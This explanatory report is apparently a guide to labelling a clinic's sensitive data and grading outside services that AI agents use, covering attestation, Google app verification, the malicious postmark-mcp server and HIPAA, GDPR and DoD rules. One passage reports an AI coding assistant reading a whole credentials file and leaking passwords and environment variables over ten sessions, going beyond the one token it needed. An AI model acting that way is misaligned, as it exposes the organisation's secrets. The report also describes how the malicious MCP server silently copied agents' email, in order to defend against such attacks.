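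Zainab and colleagues found that a simple classifier was 99.0% accurate on the raw cables because many still had classification marks, which revealed the correct label. When the researchers removed the marks, accuracy fell to 86.3%. A clinic that tested a classifier on documents already stamped "confidential" would get a similarly inflated result.

### False alarms and misses in 100,000 documents

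Precision also falls when sensitive documents are rare. About half of the cables were sensitive, but on a clinic's shared drive the share might be 2%. Estimating the BERT classifier's precision there requires its false-positive rate, the share of ordinary documents that it flags by mistake.

The test set had 8,387 sensitive cables and 7,613 ordinary ones. BERT correctly flagged 86.66% of the sensitive cables, or about 7,268. Since its precision was 92.21%, it must have flagged about 7,882 cables, of which 614 were ordinary. The false-positive rate was therefore 614 / 7,613, or about 8.07%.

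Suppose the same error rates hold for 100,000 clinic documents, of which 2,000 are sensitive:

- Caught: 2,000 × 0.8666 ≈ 1,733
- Missed: 2,000 − 1,733 = 267
- False alarms: 98,000 × 0.0807 ≈ 7,900
- Precision: 1,733 / (1,733 + 7,900) ≈ 18%

More than four in five alarms would be false. Checking the flagged documents at two minutes each would take about 320 hours, and the 267 missed documents would still be labelled ordinary. The classifier's overall accuracy would be about 92%, below the 98% the clinic could get by labelling every document ordinary. A figure such as the local model's 95.0% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the test documents were sensitive.

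A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. Hsu and Berlin set theirs so that their detector wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each type of identifier. On the clinic's 98,000 ordinary documents, the same rate would produce at most 98 false alarms per type, or about 1,200 across all 12 types. However, their detector looks only for identifiers such as card and passport numbers, so it would not recognise a set of unpublished accounts.

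The clinic could limit the damage from both kinds of error by labelling data according to its source and letting the classifier raise that label but not lower it. A miss would then matter only if the source label was too low. A false alarm could still block a harmless web search, but it could not cause a patient's letter to be released.

### Fields, files and whole sources

A label can cover a whole database, a single file or one field within it. The difference mattered in a case that the security company NordLayer uncovered and TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reported in November 2026. An engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions told the assistant to get an access token, which works like a password, from a configuration file that also held production passwords and credentials for the company's human-resources and business-intelligence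 systems.

The assistant needed only one token, but in each of ten sessions over three weeks it read the whole file and sent the contents to an outside AI service. When it later worked on a copy of the project without that file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which contained more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

A single label on the whole file would have either released every password or stopped the assistant from doing its job. With a label on each field, a policy engine could have released only the token. Having the client use the token on the assistant's behalf would be safer still, because the model's host would never receive it.

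Finer labels take more work to assign. If the clinic's patient database has 40 tables with 25 fields each, the clinic can make one labeling decision for the whole database, 40 for the tables or 1,000 for the fields. Field labels are practical in a database because a field usually holds the same kind of data in every record. Free text has no such structure. Some of the diplomatic cables had a classification code at the start of each paragraph, which meant someone had judged every paragraph separately.

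Detectors can also mark individual words, but they are better at noticing personal data than at finding exactly where it starts and ends. Vats and colleagues scored detectors with F1, which combines precision and recall. OpenAI's Privacy Filter scored 0.512 when any overlap with the right words counted, but only 0.171 when the boundaries had to match exactly. The looser result may be good enough for labelling a file, but if the clinic wants to delete the sensitive words and send the rest, a wrong boundary could leave half of a patient's address in the text.

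### The Copilot failure of January and February 2026

Even a correct label has no effect if the software ignores it. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's emails and files. In early 2026, it summarised emails that customers had labelled confidential and told it not to use.

The customers' emails carried a sensitivity label such as Confidential, and an administrator had created a data loss prevention (DLP) policy. DLP software checks where data is going and can report or block it. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows a policy of the affected type, which excludes every email and document labelled Confidential from Copilot's processing. When such a policy works, Copilot may list the item as a source but does not use its content. The site tested this after the repair with a confidential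 email about an invented "Project Bunny", and Copilot replied that it had found an email but could not disclose what it said.

During the failure, a code error let Copilot use labelled emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders, but other folders do not appear to have been affected. Office365ITPros points out that Sent Items seems an easy place to test, because confidential messages end up there.

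Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft's advisory, CW1226324, is dated 3 February, and by 10 February the company was rolling out a fix that it expected to complete by 24 February. At least some customers were therefore exposed for days or weeks after the first reports. CPO Magazine reports that emails from before 20 February may have been affected and that it is unclear when the problem began, so it may have started long before anyone noticed.

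*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft's statement to ITPro that the error "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". Microsoft said its access controls and data protection policies had remained intact, but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the protected emails. The claim about access is plausible because the users had written the emails themselves. However, access controls determine which people may read an email, while the customers' policy covered whether an AI system could process it. A clinic that had promised to keep patients' letters out of AI tools would have broken that promise even if no unauthorised employee saw a letter.

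Microsoft's email service already held these messages, so the error may not have sent them to a new company. The same error in a client that used a separate model host would have sent them to one.

The policy missed labelled files on a computer's own disk for a different reason. Copilot looked up a file's label using the file's address in Microsoft's cloud storage, which local files don't have. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that Office would pass the label on directly, with the rollout starting in mid-April. According to Microsoft's documentation, the policy also excludes calendar invitations and emails sent before 2025. A clinic could look for such gaps by putting a labelled dummy document in every folder and on every device the assistant can reach, asking the assistant about each one, and repeating the test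 after software updates.

### How often DLP software blocks data in time

DLP products often detect a leak without preventing it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (October 2026) draws on a survey of 433 IT and security professionals. Among those whose organisations had lost data, only 16% said that DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. Just over a third of incidents were discovered after the data had left, according to IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?*. Respondents named generative AI as a data loss risk more often than any other route, but only 29% could routinely produce a report on the sensitive data sent to AI tools in the past 30 days.

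The survey's sponsor, Jazz, sells a DLP product that it promotes as a replacement for rule-based ones, so it benefits from findings that make existing products look weak. The 16% comes from a question that covered only organisations that had lost data, and only their most significant incident, so it is not the share of all attempted leaks that DLP stops. It probably leaves out many routine cases in which the software blocked an email and nobody thought of it as an incident. The Alliance also reports that false positives and pressure from the business limit how strictly organisations enforce their rules. An administrator who faced 7,900 false alarms might well switch the software from blocking to reporting.

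## Grading external services

A label records how sensitive a patient's letter is. The clinic also has to decide how far to trust the translation company before the policy engine can release the letter. The evidence for that decision ranges from a verified name to cryptographic proof of what software the company runs. Stronger evidence makes it harder for the company to be careless or dishonest without the clinic finding out.

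### Names, promises, contracts and audits

A service should at least have a verified identity. Under Google's *Verification requirements*, the developer of an app that accesses Google accounts must prove ownership of the app's web domain and publish a home page and privacy policy there. This makes impersonation harder and gives the clinic someone to hold responsible, but a verified company can still mishandle letters.

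Most providers also publish promises about how they treat data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical description of the company's cloud AI system, explains why outsiders can rarely check these promises. A promise made in good faith could become false if a software update accidentally started logging requests, or if a server that directs traffic recorded thousands of them while engineers were fixing a fault.

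A contract makes such promises enforceable, and for some kinds of data the law requires one. The clinic would want its model host to agree not to train on the clinic's data, to delete prompts after a fixed time, to name every subcontractor and to give notice before changing any of this. The clinic could then claim compensation, but only for breaches it discovered.

Terms can differ between models on the same platform. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 came to Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, with mandatory 30-day data retention, whereas Bedrock had previously operated with zero retention. A clinic that had given Bedrock a single grade would have needed to give this model a separate, lower one.

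The value of an outside audit depends on what the auditor examined and for how long. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) reports on a review of Google's cloud AI system by NCC Group, a security firm Google hired. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it, including 15 on the public summary. They did not examine the phone apps that use the system or the AMD-based computing platform beneath part of it. An audit also describes a system as it was on certain dates, and the provider may have changed the software since.

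### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a client check what software a server runs before sending it data. The server's processor computes a digest of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It then signs the digest with a key built into the hardware. The software usually runs in an enclave, an isolated area whose memory the machine's administrators cannot read.

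Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone:

1. Apple adds the digest of each software release to a public log that nobody can edit without detection.
2. A PCC server starts up, running only code that Apple has signed, and its security chip certifies the digest along with an encryption key.
3. The phone compares the server's digest with the public log.
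4. If it finds a match, the phone encrypts the request so that only a server it has checked can read it.
5. The server replies and deletes the request.

If Apple added code that recorded users' requests, the software's digest would change, and phones would not send data to it until the new digest appeared in the log. Researchers could inspect the software once Apple published it, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to do so. Phones may therefore use a version for weeks before any outsider has seen it.

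Google's Private AI Compute also runs in protected hardware, but the phone relies on Google to check that hardware. The phone encrypts data to a key that Google holds in an internal key store. The key store decrypts the data only for a server that has a token from Borg Prime, the system that assigns work across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation. Anderson and colleagues conclude that this gives users a high level of protection from rogue employees. Google as an organisation could still extract data by having Borg Prime approve a modified server.

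Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the company publishes digests of the software and plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open alternative, still found Google's assurances hard to verify because the code was closed and no program file was available to inspect. On this evidence, Apple's system deserves a higher grade than Google's for outside verification.

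Anderson and colleagues argue that some trust in the hardware maker is unavoidable. The chip needs access to the unencrypted data to run the model, so its designer could build in a way to copy the data out. Techniques for computing on encrypted data avoid this need for trust in theory, but they work only for simple tasks, and running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

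Apple partly addressed this problem in 2026, when it began running some PCC requests on Google's cloud. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak user data needs attestation rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps its own tamper-evident list of the machines. The company was phasing in the full protections over a summer preview, so a grade based on the finished design would have been too high at first.

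Attestation identifies software but doesn't show that the software is safe. A server can correctly attest to a program with a serious bug, which only inspection or testing will find. The digest also has to cover everything that matters, including an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) describes an attack that swaps the weights as the server loads the model, which checking the surrounding program alone might miss. Apple protects the integrity of its model files in the same way as its code.

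The hardware can have flaws too. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describes a weakness in AMD firmware, announced in April 2026, that could have let someone who controlled the host machine compromise protected virtual machines. Google had already applied a fix. Two months earlier, it had announced several flaws in the firmware for Intel's version of the technology. A client should therefore check the firmware version as well as the application's digest, and refuse servers that lack the latest fixes.

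Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted in InfoQ, asks what happens to Apple's guarantees if a government makes a demand that binds Google but not Apple. If the design works, Google has no readable data to hand over, but attestation can't rule out that a court or government will order Google to help defeat the design.

Attestation covers only one machine. If an agent on an attested server sends a patient's details to a search company, attestation no longer protects those details. It also doesn't make the model's answers correct, so the clinic still has to judge the integrity of a service separately.

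For a long time, only companies that controlled both the device and the server could easily use these checks. In 2026, Google Cloud released tools that let an ordinary client verify a server and then send it encrypted prompts. A clinic with a technical team could now require attestation from its model host.

### Google's three classes of permission

Google has graded outside apps' access to user data for years. An app that wants data from a Google account asks the user for one or more permissions, which Google calls scopes. Each scope covers a type of data and a degree of access. Google sorts scopes into three classes and requires more evidence from the developer for each higher class.

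| Class | Examples | What Google reviews | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitive | Basic sign-in | Identity and branding | 2–3 business days |
| Sensitive | Reading calendar events, adding a contact, sending email | Also the app's purpose and need for access | 10 business days |
| Restricted | Reading Gmail messages, managing all of a user's Drive files | Also the type of app and, in many cases, its security | 6 weeks |

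The times come from Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* and depend on how quickly developers respond. The class depends on the action as well as the data. Permission to send email is classed as sensitive, while permission to read it is in the higher, restricted class, so an app that only sends messages is not allowed to request access to the whole mailbox. For both sensitive and restricted permissions, the developer submits a video of the app in use and explains why a narrower permission would not work.

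Approved developers must also follow rules on how they handle the data. Google's policy for Gmail, Drive and its other Workspace products now mentions MCP. It bans selling the data, using it for advertising and training AI models on it, except for a model personalised to that user. A developer's employees may not read a user's data except in a few cases, such as a security investigation. Developers must protect their apps against prompt injection. These rules work like contract terms, and Google can enforce them by cutting off access.

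### The yearly security assessment

Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires an independent security assessment for any app that uses restricted permissions and can access the data from or through a third-party server. The developer must repeat the assessment at least every 12 months. The assessor tests the whole app each time, even if nothing has changed, and the developer must fix any serious problems before receiving a letter of approval.

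The assessors follow the Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA), a standard from the App Defense Alliance, which is an industry group backed by Google, Meta and Microsoft. Google decides how thorough each assessment must be, based on the sensitivity of the data, the number of users and its own risk indicators. In a Tier 3 assessment, the assessor also examines the settings of the live cloud system. An app can move up a tier from one year to the next, but Google's *Security Assessment* says that an app assessed at Tier 3 stays there.

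Google's help pages still use CASA tiers, while App Defense Alliance's *Assurance Levels* describes two levels with identical requirements. At the higher level, a laboratory tests the app, the infrastructure it runs on and every place it stores user data. A Tier 3 app has been examined more closely than a Tier 2 app because Google considered it riskier, so a clinic should not read a CASA tier as a safety score.

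The assessment looks for accidental weaknesses more than for malice. App Defense Alliance's *Update 03-29-2023* (2023) cut the requirements from 134 to 73, mostly because they overlapped. It also dropped checks for hidden malicious code. The group explained that reviewers would have had to read every line and could still have missed a well-designed backdoor. The update added a requirement that developers sort their sensitive data into protection levels and set rules for each, much as the clinic does.

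### Exceptions and criticisms

Google does not review apps that only the developer and a few acquaintances use, apps still in testing, or apps that access only their own data. Unverified apps that request sensitive or restricted permissions display a warning and can have at most 100 users over the project's lifetime. When an administrator installs an app for a whole organisation, the developer can skip the branding check but not the review of sensitive or restricted permissions.

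Apps for internal use are also exempt. A clinic could build its own assistant, connect it to every employee's mailbox and send the contents to a model host, all without a review by Google. The exemption makes sense because the clinic is responsible for its own mail, but it means the clinic itself has to grade the host.

The rules suggest that an app that keeps all data on the user's device needs no assessment, but two developers report otherwise. In *MailMate passed the CASA tier 2 security assessment (hurrah?)*, Nielsen (2025) describes having to get his desktop email program assessed every year. In *What happened to Local App Gmail API access?*, loknload (2026) reports that Google demanded an assessment for an iPhone app. Two cases don't establish a general practice, but a developer would be unwise to count on this exception.

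Small developers have long complained about the cost of Google's security assessments. MediaPost's *Google's Demand For Costly Security Assessments Hurting Small Developers* reported early fees of up to $75,000. Fees have since fallen a long way, although Google ended a free self-scanning option in 2024. Nielsen found prices of $540 to $1,800 from Google's preferred assessor in 2025, or $1,800 to $6,300 without Google's discount. Even the lower prices can be a burden for a free or experimental app.

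The cost can encourage developers to request less user data. In *CASA Assessment* (Temple, 2026), a developer facing a fee of at least $675 asks for advice, and someone suggests looking for a sensitive permission to replace the restricted one. An app that makes this change avoids the fee and has access to less of its users' data.

Nielsen mainly objects that an assessment relies on the developer's good faith. A dishonest developer could submit clean code for testing and distribute something else, or replace the entire program the day after passing. He contrasts this with Apple, which checks certain protections in every release of his program. Nielsen has a financial interest in the matter because he has to pay, but he is right that a developer can change the program after passing. This is true even at Tier 3, where the assessor looks at the live system and is probably harder to deceive.

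### The postmark-mcp impostor

In September 2025, a developer used a harmless-looking update to steal email from users of postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let AI agents send messages through Postmark, a commercial email service. The developer distributed the server on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages.

Postmark was not involved with the package. The company's own MCP server had the same name, but its code was on GitHub and the company had not released it on npm. The impostor copied the genuine code and left in the name of its author, Jabal Torres, who works at Postmark according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. Someone else published the copy on npm under the username phanpak.

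The early versions worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 then added a line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email, including any password resets, invoices or confidential documents, to an address at giftshop.club, a domain apparently linked to the developer. The security company Koi noticed the change and published its findings on 25 September. The developer deleted the package from npm without explanation, but copies that people had already installed kept forwarding mail.

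A policy engine could not have detected the theft of the clinic's letters by inspecting the tool's arguments. The source code in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) shows that the model supplied the recipient, subject and text as usual, and the server added the blind copy after receiving them. The server then reported that it had sent the email and listed only the intended recipient.

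Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, and Paubox gives a total of 1,643 before the package disappeared. Nobody knows from these figures how much mail the developer received. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day by assuming that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, that each represented one organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

1,500 × 0.2 = 300 organisations

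300 × 10 = 3,000 emails a day; 300 × 50 = 15,000 emails a day

Koi, which sells a product that blocks such packages, calls this figure a guess. The true figure could be much lower, because download counts include repeat installations and downloads by automated systems.

Koi and Postmark both describe a developer who built up trust over 15 versions, and Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. This one was legitimate for about two days, so the number of versions made its track record look longer than it was. Snyk's timeline dates the first version to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, and iTnews' *First malicious MCP server for AI found* also dates the malicious code to two days after the first release.

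### Tying a grade to a version

If the clinic had approved postmark-mcp by name after testing version 1.0.15, its approval would have carried over to the version that stole mail. A grade for installed software should apply only to the exact code that someone reviewed, and an update should have no grade until someone has reviewed the changes. That review would have been short here, because Snyk found only one notable change between the harmless version 1.0.15 and the malicious 1.0.18.

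Version numbers are not enough to identify the code, because the developer chooses them. The malicious package that npm listed as 1.0.18 gave its version as 1.0.14 in its own description file, and the running server reported its version to clients as 1.0.0. The clinic should record a digest of the code, as phones do with Apple's servers. It also needs to lock the versions of the libraries the package uses. The description file for postmark-mcp automatically accepted newer releases of all five of its libraries if the first part of the version number stayed the same, so one of them could have become malicious without any change to the package itself.

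A waiting period would also help, but only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime. Eight days passed between the last malicious release and Koi's report, so a clinic that waited two weeks before installing any update would have avoided this attack. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the clinic would need a faster review for those.

Popularity should not count as evidence. A download count records how many times people or machines fetched a package, not whether anyone read the code. Attackers also benefit from choosing a name people already trust. A yearly assessment such as CASA would not have helped against a package that appeared and disappeared within ten days.

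Legitimate services need regrading too. Postmark's genuine MCP server had four tools when it launched and 24 a year later. A clinic that approved it at launch for sending email would not have considered what the later tools could read or change. The clinic should review a service's grade when the service adds tools, changes its terms, gets a new owner or starts using a new subcontractor. It should also give each grade an expiry date in case nobody notices a change.

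A server that runs on the provider's machines is harder to track, because the provider can replace the code without sending the clinic anything. The clinic can compute a digest of the tool names, descriptions and argument schemas that the server lists, and suspend the grade if the digest changes. This would detect a new tool but not an extra line of code that copies emails. The clinic would need attestation to detect that, or would have to rely on the provider's contract and auditors.

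### What connector directories check

Many users find MCP servers through public directories, but a listing usually doesn't mean that anyone has checked the service, so the clinic can't rely on it in place of its own check. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) warns that a server in the official MCP registry is no more trustworthy than any other community package. When the paper appeared, Slack had no official MCP server, but a public package index listed two servers called slack-mcp-server and slack-mcp-server-v2.

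Some directories did not check that their entries worked. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found dead links, empty projects and missing setup instructions. One developer-submitted setup example on the directory mcp.so contained a working GitHub access token. Operators who miss an empty project or a published access token are unlikely to find a hidden blind copy.

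Impersonation on npm has continued since the Postmark case. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), a record from June, describes a package that posed as the official MCP server for the Postgres database. When installed, the package ran a program that sent out details of the user's computer, before any agent had called a tool. The clinic therefore has to check a package before installing it, not just before its first use.

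Google's review of apps that use restricted permissions is far more demanding, because it covers identity, purpose and often security. But it applies only to access to Google data, so it is little help in judging what the same connector does with a patient database. The App Defense Alliance has a public directory of apps that passed laboratory tests. All 45 entries at its launch in May 2026 were mobile apps, and the Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026) says the group was still developing an assessment for AI.

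A poorly vetted directory can undermine later checks. *MCP-DPT* (2026) points out that once a malicious server is listed, the client can run it exactly as designed and still cause harm. Well-vetted directories have limits too. *Exposed by Design* argues that outsiders can only tell whether a server enforces logins and access limits by testing it while it runs. The clinic could use a directory to find services, then send its own test data to each one before grading it.

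### Subcontractors

A service's grade also depends on every other company that can read the data. Suppose the clinic's translation company has passed a strict audit but uses an outside language model, whose host keeps prompts for 30 days under a policy that nobody has checked. The clinic's letters then get only the protection that the host provides. The simplest rule gives the whole service the lowest grade in the chain:

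service grade = min(translation company, cloud provider, model host)

Even this rule may be too generous when the chain is long. If five companies can read the letters and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. The chain is therefore riskier than any single company in it, even though all five might deserve the same grade.

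Companies that handle only encrypted data matter less. PCC requests pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's network address from Apple but cannot read the request. A provider can also limit how much it has to trust a subcontractor. When Apple uses Google's cloud, Google supplies the machines, but Apple devices accept only software that Apple has approved. The clinic can leave a subcontractor out of the calculation if good technical evidence shows that the subcontractor cannot read the data.

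The clinic needs one grade for the company that delivers the mail and another for the connector, the software that links to that company's service, even when the service is well known. Postmark's own systems remained secure while postmark-mcp, an impostor connector, copied the mail of Postmark's customers. A high grade for Postmark would have been accurate, but it would not have helped anyone who had installed the impostor.

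Google makes developers responsible for their contractors' compliance with its data rules, and its reviewers seem to consider where data might go next. In *Google OAuth verification rejected*, a user of the automation platform n8n reports that Google refused broad access to spreadsheets and asked for assurance that no Google data would reach AI services. The user says they removed every AI component from the project in response. This is one user's account, but the clinic could also ask its suppliers whether its data will reach AI services.

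Suppliers will not always give the clinic an honest or complete answer. In the Dragos experiment with fake passwords, some prompts sent to American providers ended up with Chinese AI organisations. The contract should therefore require the supplier to list its subcontractors, including any backup providers, and to tell the clinic before sending data to a new one. Until the clinic has checked the new subcontractor, it should grade the service as it would a company it knows nothing about.

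## Laws and government rules that tie data classes to recipients

The law may prohibit the clinic from sending a patient's letter to the translation company, even if the company has earned a high grade. Several laws restrict which outside parties may receive which data, and the clinic's own scheme has to be at least as strict. The US Defense Department examines each cloud service before allowing it to hold sensitive data. US health law requires a signed contract, EU restrictions also depend on the country the data goes to, and a US Justice Department rule depends on the recipient's ties to certain countries.

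### Defense Department impact levels

The US Defense Department sorts the data it keeps in commercial clouds into four impact levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because it merged level 1 into 2 and level 3 into 4. The Defense Information Systems Agency's guide, *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), bases the levels on the sensitivity of the information and the damage its loss would do.

The type of information separates the upper levels, 4, 5 and 6. DISA describes the potential harm in the same words for all three, a "serious adverse effect". Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information (CUI), which a law or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. A military clinic's patient records would normally belong there.

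| Level | Data allowed | Who may share the hardware | Provider's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public data and other low-risk unclassified data | Anyone, including the public | No citizenship rule among DISA's added controls |
| 4 | CUI and other mission data | Mainly US government bodies and their contractors, with strong software separation | US citizens, nationals or "US persons", a term that includes permanent residents |
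| 5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal bodies only | As for level 4 |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Federal bodies only, on a closed system in approved facilities | US citizens eligible for access to classified information |

DISA requires providers to keep the Defense Department's data under exclusive US jurisdiction, so that foreign governments cannot seize it. The official responsible for the data can approve another location, and providers may cache nonsensitive data anywhere in the world. The customer also has to check that the provider's terms do not put the data under another country's law, which can happen even if the data centre is on US soil.

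The staff rules became stricter in June 2026. According to *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), an account of the latest guide by the compliance consultancy InfusionPoints, anyone at the provider with access to a system at level 4 or above now needs a Tier 3 background investigation, the kind the government uses for Secret clearances. The guide counts all such staff as administrators, so the rule can apply to support engineers and contractors. InfusionPoints argues for introducing the rule gradually because providers cannot control how fast the government investigates people.

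A service receives its level through a provisional authorisation, which starts from FedRAMP, the common programme through which US agencies assess cloud services. An accredited outside assessor does the testing. A FedRAMP Moderate rating is enough for level 2. Level 4 adds the department's own requirements, and levels 5 and 6 start from FedRAMP High. An authorisation covers its own level and all lower levels, but no higher ones.

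The authorisation applies to one service, not to the company that sells it. If that service runs on another company's service, DISA can withdraw the authorisation when the other service loses its own. The provider must give 30 days' notice of significant changes and six months' notice of a new owner, and may use the data only as its contract specifies. One of the customer's officials must also accept the risk of that particular use before any data moves. The clinic could divide the work the same way, with one person grading services and another approving what each task sends to them.

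DISA's guide is inconsistent about shared hardware at level 5. One passage accepts software separation from other customers at levels 2, 4 and 5. Another, marked as under review, requires physical separation from anyone outside the federal government. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* describes a level 5 authorisation for a service that shares data centres with Google's public cloud and isolates customers through software, so DISA seems to accept at least some designs of this kind.

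Grades are also easy to misread after the scale changes. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 5 (IL5)* describes level 5 as suitable for data rated up to moderate for confidentiality and integrity, but DISA's 2025 guide sets both at high. Microsoft cites an older guide. The department has retired that guide, according to Schellman's *What are the 2024 DoD Cloud Computing Security Requirements (SRG)* (2024).

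FedRAMP's scale is also changing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that classes B, C and D replace Low, Moderate and High, with a new class A for providers working towards a higher one. The new rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, and the older authorisations should end by the close of 2028, according to Mondaq's *Time For A Change*. A policy engine that stores a grade should therefore also store which edition of the scale the grade comes from.

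At a military clinic, the level of a patient's record would limit which host could run the model and which tools could receive any part of the record. Google Cloud's list of authorised services includes its Gemini models and its translation service, but does not separate level 4 from level 5. Google's Assured Workloads product stops developers from using services outside the authorised set, much as a policy engine would. An unauthorised search company could not receive search terms containing controlled unclassified information (CUI).

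The agent's developers must follow the same rule. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) makes the department's program managers responsible for stopping outside developers from moving CUI to their own corporate networks or to any level 2 system. A contractor who pasted a patient record into a coding assistant at level 2 would break this rule, even if the finished agent complied.

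### HIPAA and the signed agreement

In the United States, the privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) apply when an insurer, a healthcare provider such as a clinic, or a company working for either holds health information that identifies a patient. HIPAA mostly does not rank this information by sensitivity, although psychotherapy notes have extra rules.

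HIPAA grades outside companies mainly by whether they have signed a contract. A company that creates, receives, stores or transmits patient information on the clinic's behalf is a business associate. The clinic must have a business associate agreement with it before sharing anything. Among other things, the agreement must:

- set out how the company may use and disclose the information
- require safeguards and the reporting of breaches
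- bind any subcontractor that handles the information to the same restrictions
- require the company to return or destroy the information when the contract ends, if feasible

The clinic does not have to audit the company, so the agreement shows that the company promised to protect the records, but not that it does so. The law still requires the agreement, even when there is stronger technical evidence. Federal guidance treats a cloud company as a business associate even if it stores only encrypted records and has no key. The clinic might reasonably leave such a company out when it grades a chain of subcontractors, but it would still need a signed agreement. A narrow exception covers carriers that only transport information, such as the postal service and internet providers.

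Whether a company has to sign an agreement also depends on whom it works for. The clinic needs one with its own email provider, which stores letters on the clinic's behalf, but not with the patient's email provider, which works for the patient.

Even with a signed agreement in place, the minimum-necessary rule requires the clinic to make reasonable efforts to limit what it uses, requests or discloses to what the purpose requires. The rule does not apply when the clinic sends information to the patient or to another healthcare provider for treatment. A specialist may therefore receive the full record, while a billing company should receive only what it needs to prepare the bill.

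For an agent, this means checking the arguments of a tool call as well as its destination. A search for interactions between an epilepsy drug and an antidepressant needs the drugs' names but not the patient's. The model's host should receive the patient's medication list, not 20 years of notes. Under HIPAA, clinics must write standard procedures for routine disclosures and review unusual ones individually. A policy engine could do the same by limiting each routine tool to a fixed set of fields and sending any other request to a staff member.

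If the agent sends the patient's name and both drugs to a search company that has signed no agreement with the clinic, the clinic has made a disclosure that HIPAA forbids. This is true even if the company deletes the query at once. The law presumes a breach unless the clinic can show a low probability that the information was compromised. To show this, the clinic must consider what the query contained, who received it, whether anyone acquired or viewed it, and what the clinic did to reduce the risk. Otherwise, it must notify the patient without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach.

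Regulators have punished clinics solely for lacking a business associate agreement. In 2016, Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic in North Carolina paid $750,000 to settle a federal case over the X-ray films and related information of 17,300 patients. The clinic had not signed an agreement before giving them to a company that was to digitise the images in return for the silver in the films. An operator can also be liable without a contract, because a company that does a business associate's work counts as a business associate even if it hasn't signed an agreement.

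### GDPR roles and contracts

The clinic in the earlier examples is in the EU, so it has to follow the GDPR, including the limits on health data in Article 9. The GDPR also divides recipients into controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which use it on a controller's behalf. The clinic is a controller, and its translation company is a processor as long as it only translates.

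Article 28 allows the clinic to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. It requires a contract that names the kinds of data, the purpose and the duration. The processor must follow the clinic's documented instructions, protect the data, delete or return it at the end, and allow audits. It needs the clinic's written permission to bring in another processor. If that permission is general, the processor must announce each change so the clinic can object. The first processor remains liable to the clinic for what the other processor does.

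A processor that starts to use the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use, so one company can have both roles under the same contract. For example, a model host that trained its next model on patients' letters would need its own legal basis, and the clinic would need one for giving it the letters.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), explains how these roles apply to tool calls. The AEPD describes it as an introduction, and it does not assess any particular use. It creates no legal duties, but it matters because the AEPD enforces the GDPR in Spain. The table applies the document's main cases to the clinic.

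| What the agent does | Operator's role |
|---|---|
| Looks up a drug's price, with nothing to link the request to a person | None under the GDPR |
| Sends text without personal data to a service that links requests to a user in order to remember context | Processor |
| Sends a patient's letter for translation | Processor |
| Retrieves a person's entry from an official register | Separate controller |
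| Sends treatment details to the patient's insurer | Separate controller |
| Runs entirely on another company's agent service | Processor |

A company's role under the GDPR depends on the content of the call as well as the tool the agent uses. The translation company may have no role when it translates the clinic's opening hours, but it becomes a processor when it translates a letter. A policy engine that checks only the tool's name would handle both calls the same way, so it also needs to check the label on the text.

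The AEPD expects the controller to document every data flow and the role of each third party. If an agent brings in new recipients, the clinic must tell patients who they are and update its internal record of how it uses personal data. The AEPD also observes that online services often change their terms unilaterally and without notice, and it recommends checking those terms throughout the agent's life.

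### The order of transfer grounds

When personal data leaves the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU and three neighbouring countries, Articles 44 to 49 add a test based on the destination. Letting a separate company abroad view data remotely can count as a transfer too, so a European server does not settle the matter. The clinic has to look for a legal ground in this order:

1. **Adequacy decision (Article 45).** The European Commission has found that the country, or part of it, protects data adequately. The clinic needs no further permission for the transfer.
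2. **Safeguards (Article 46).** The recipient accepts binding protections, most often the Commission's standard contractual clauses. Patients must have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies.
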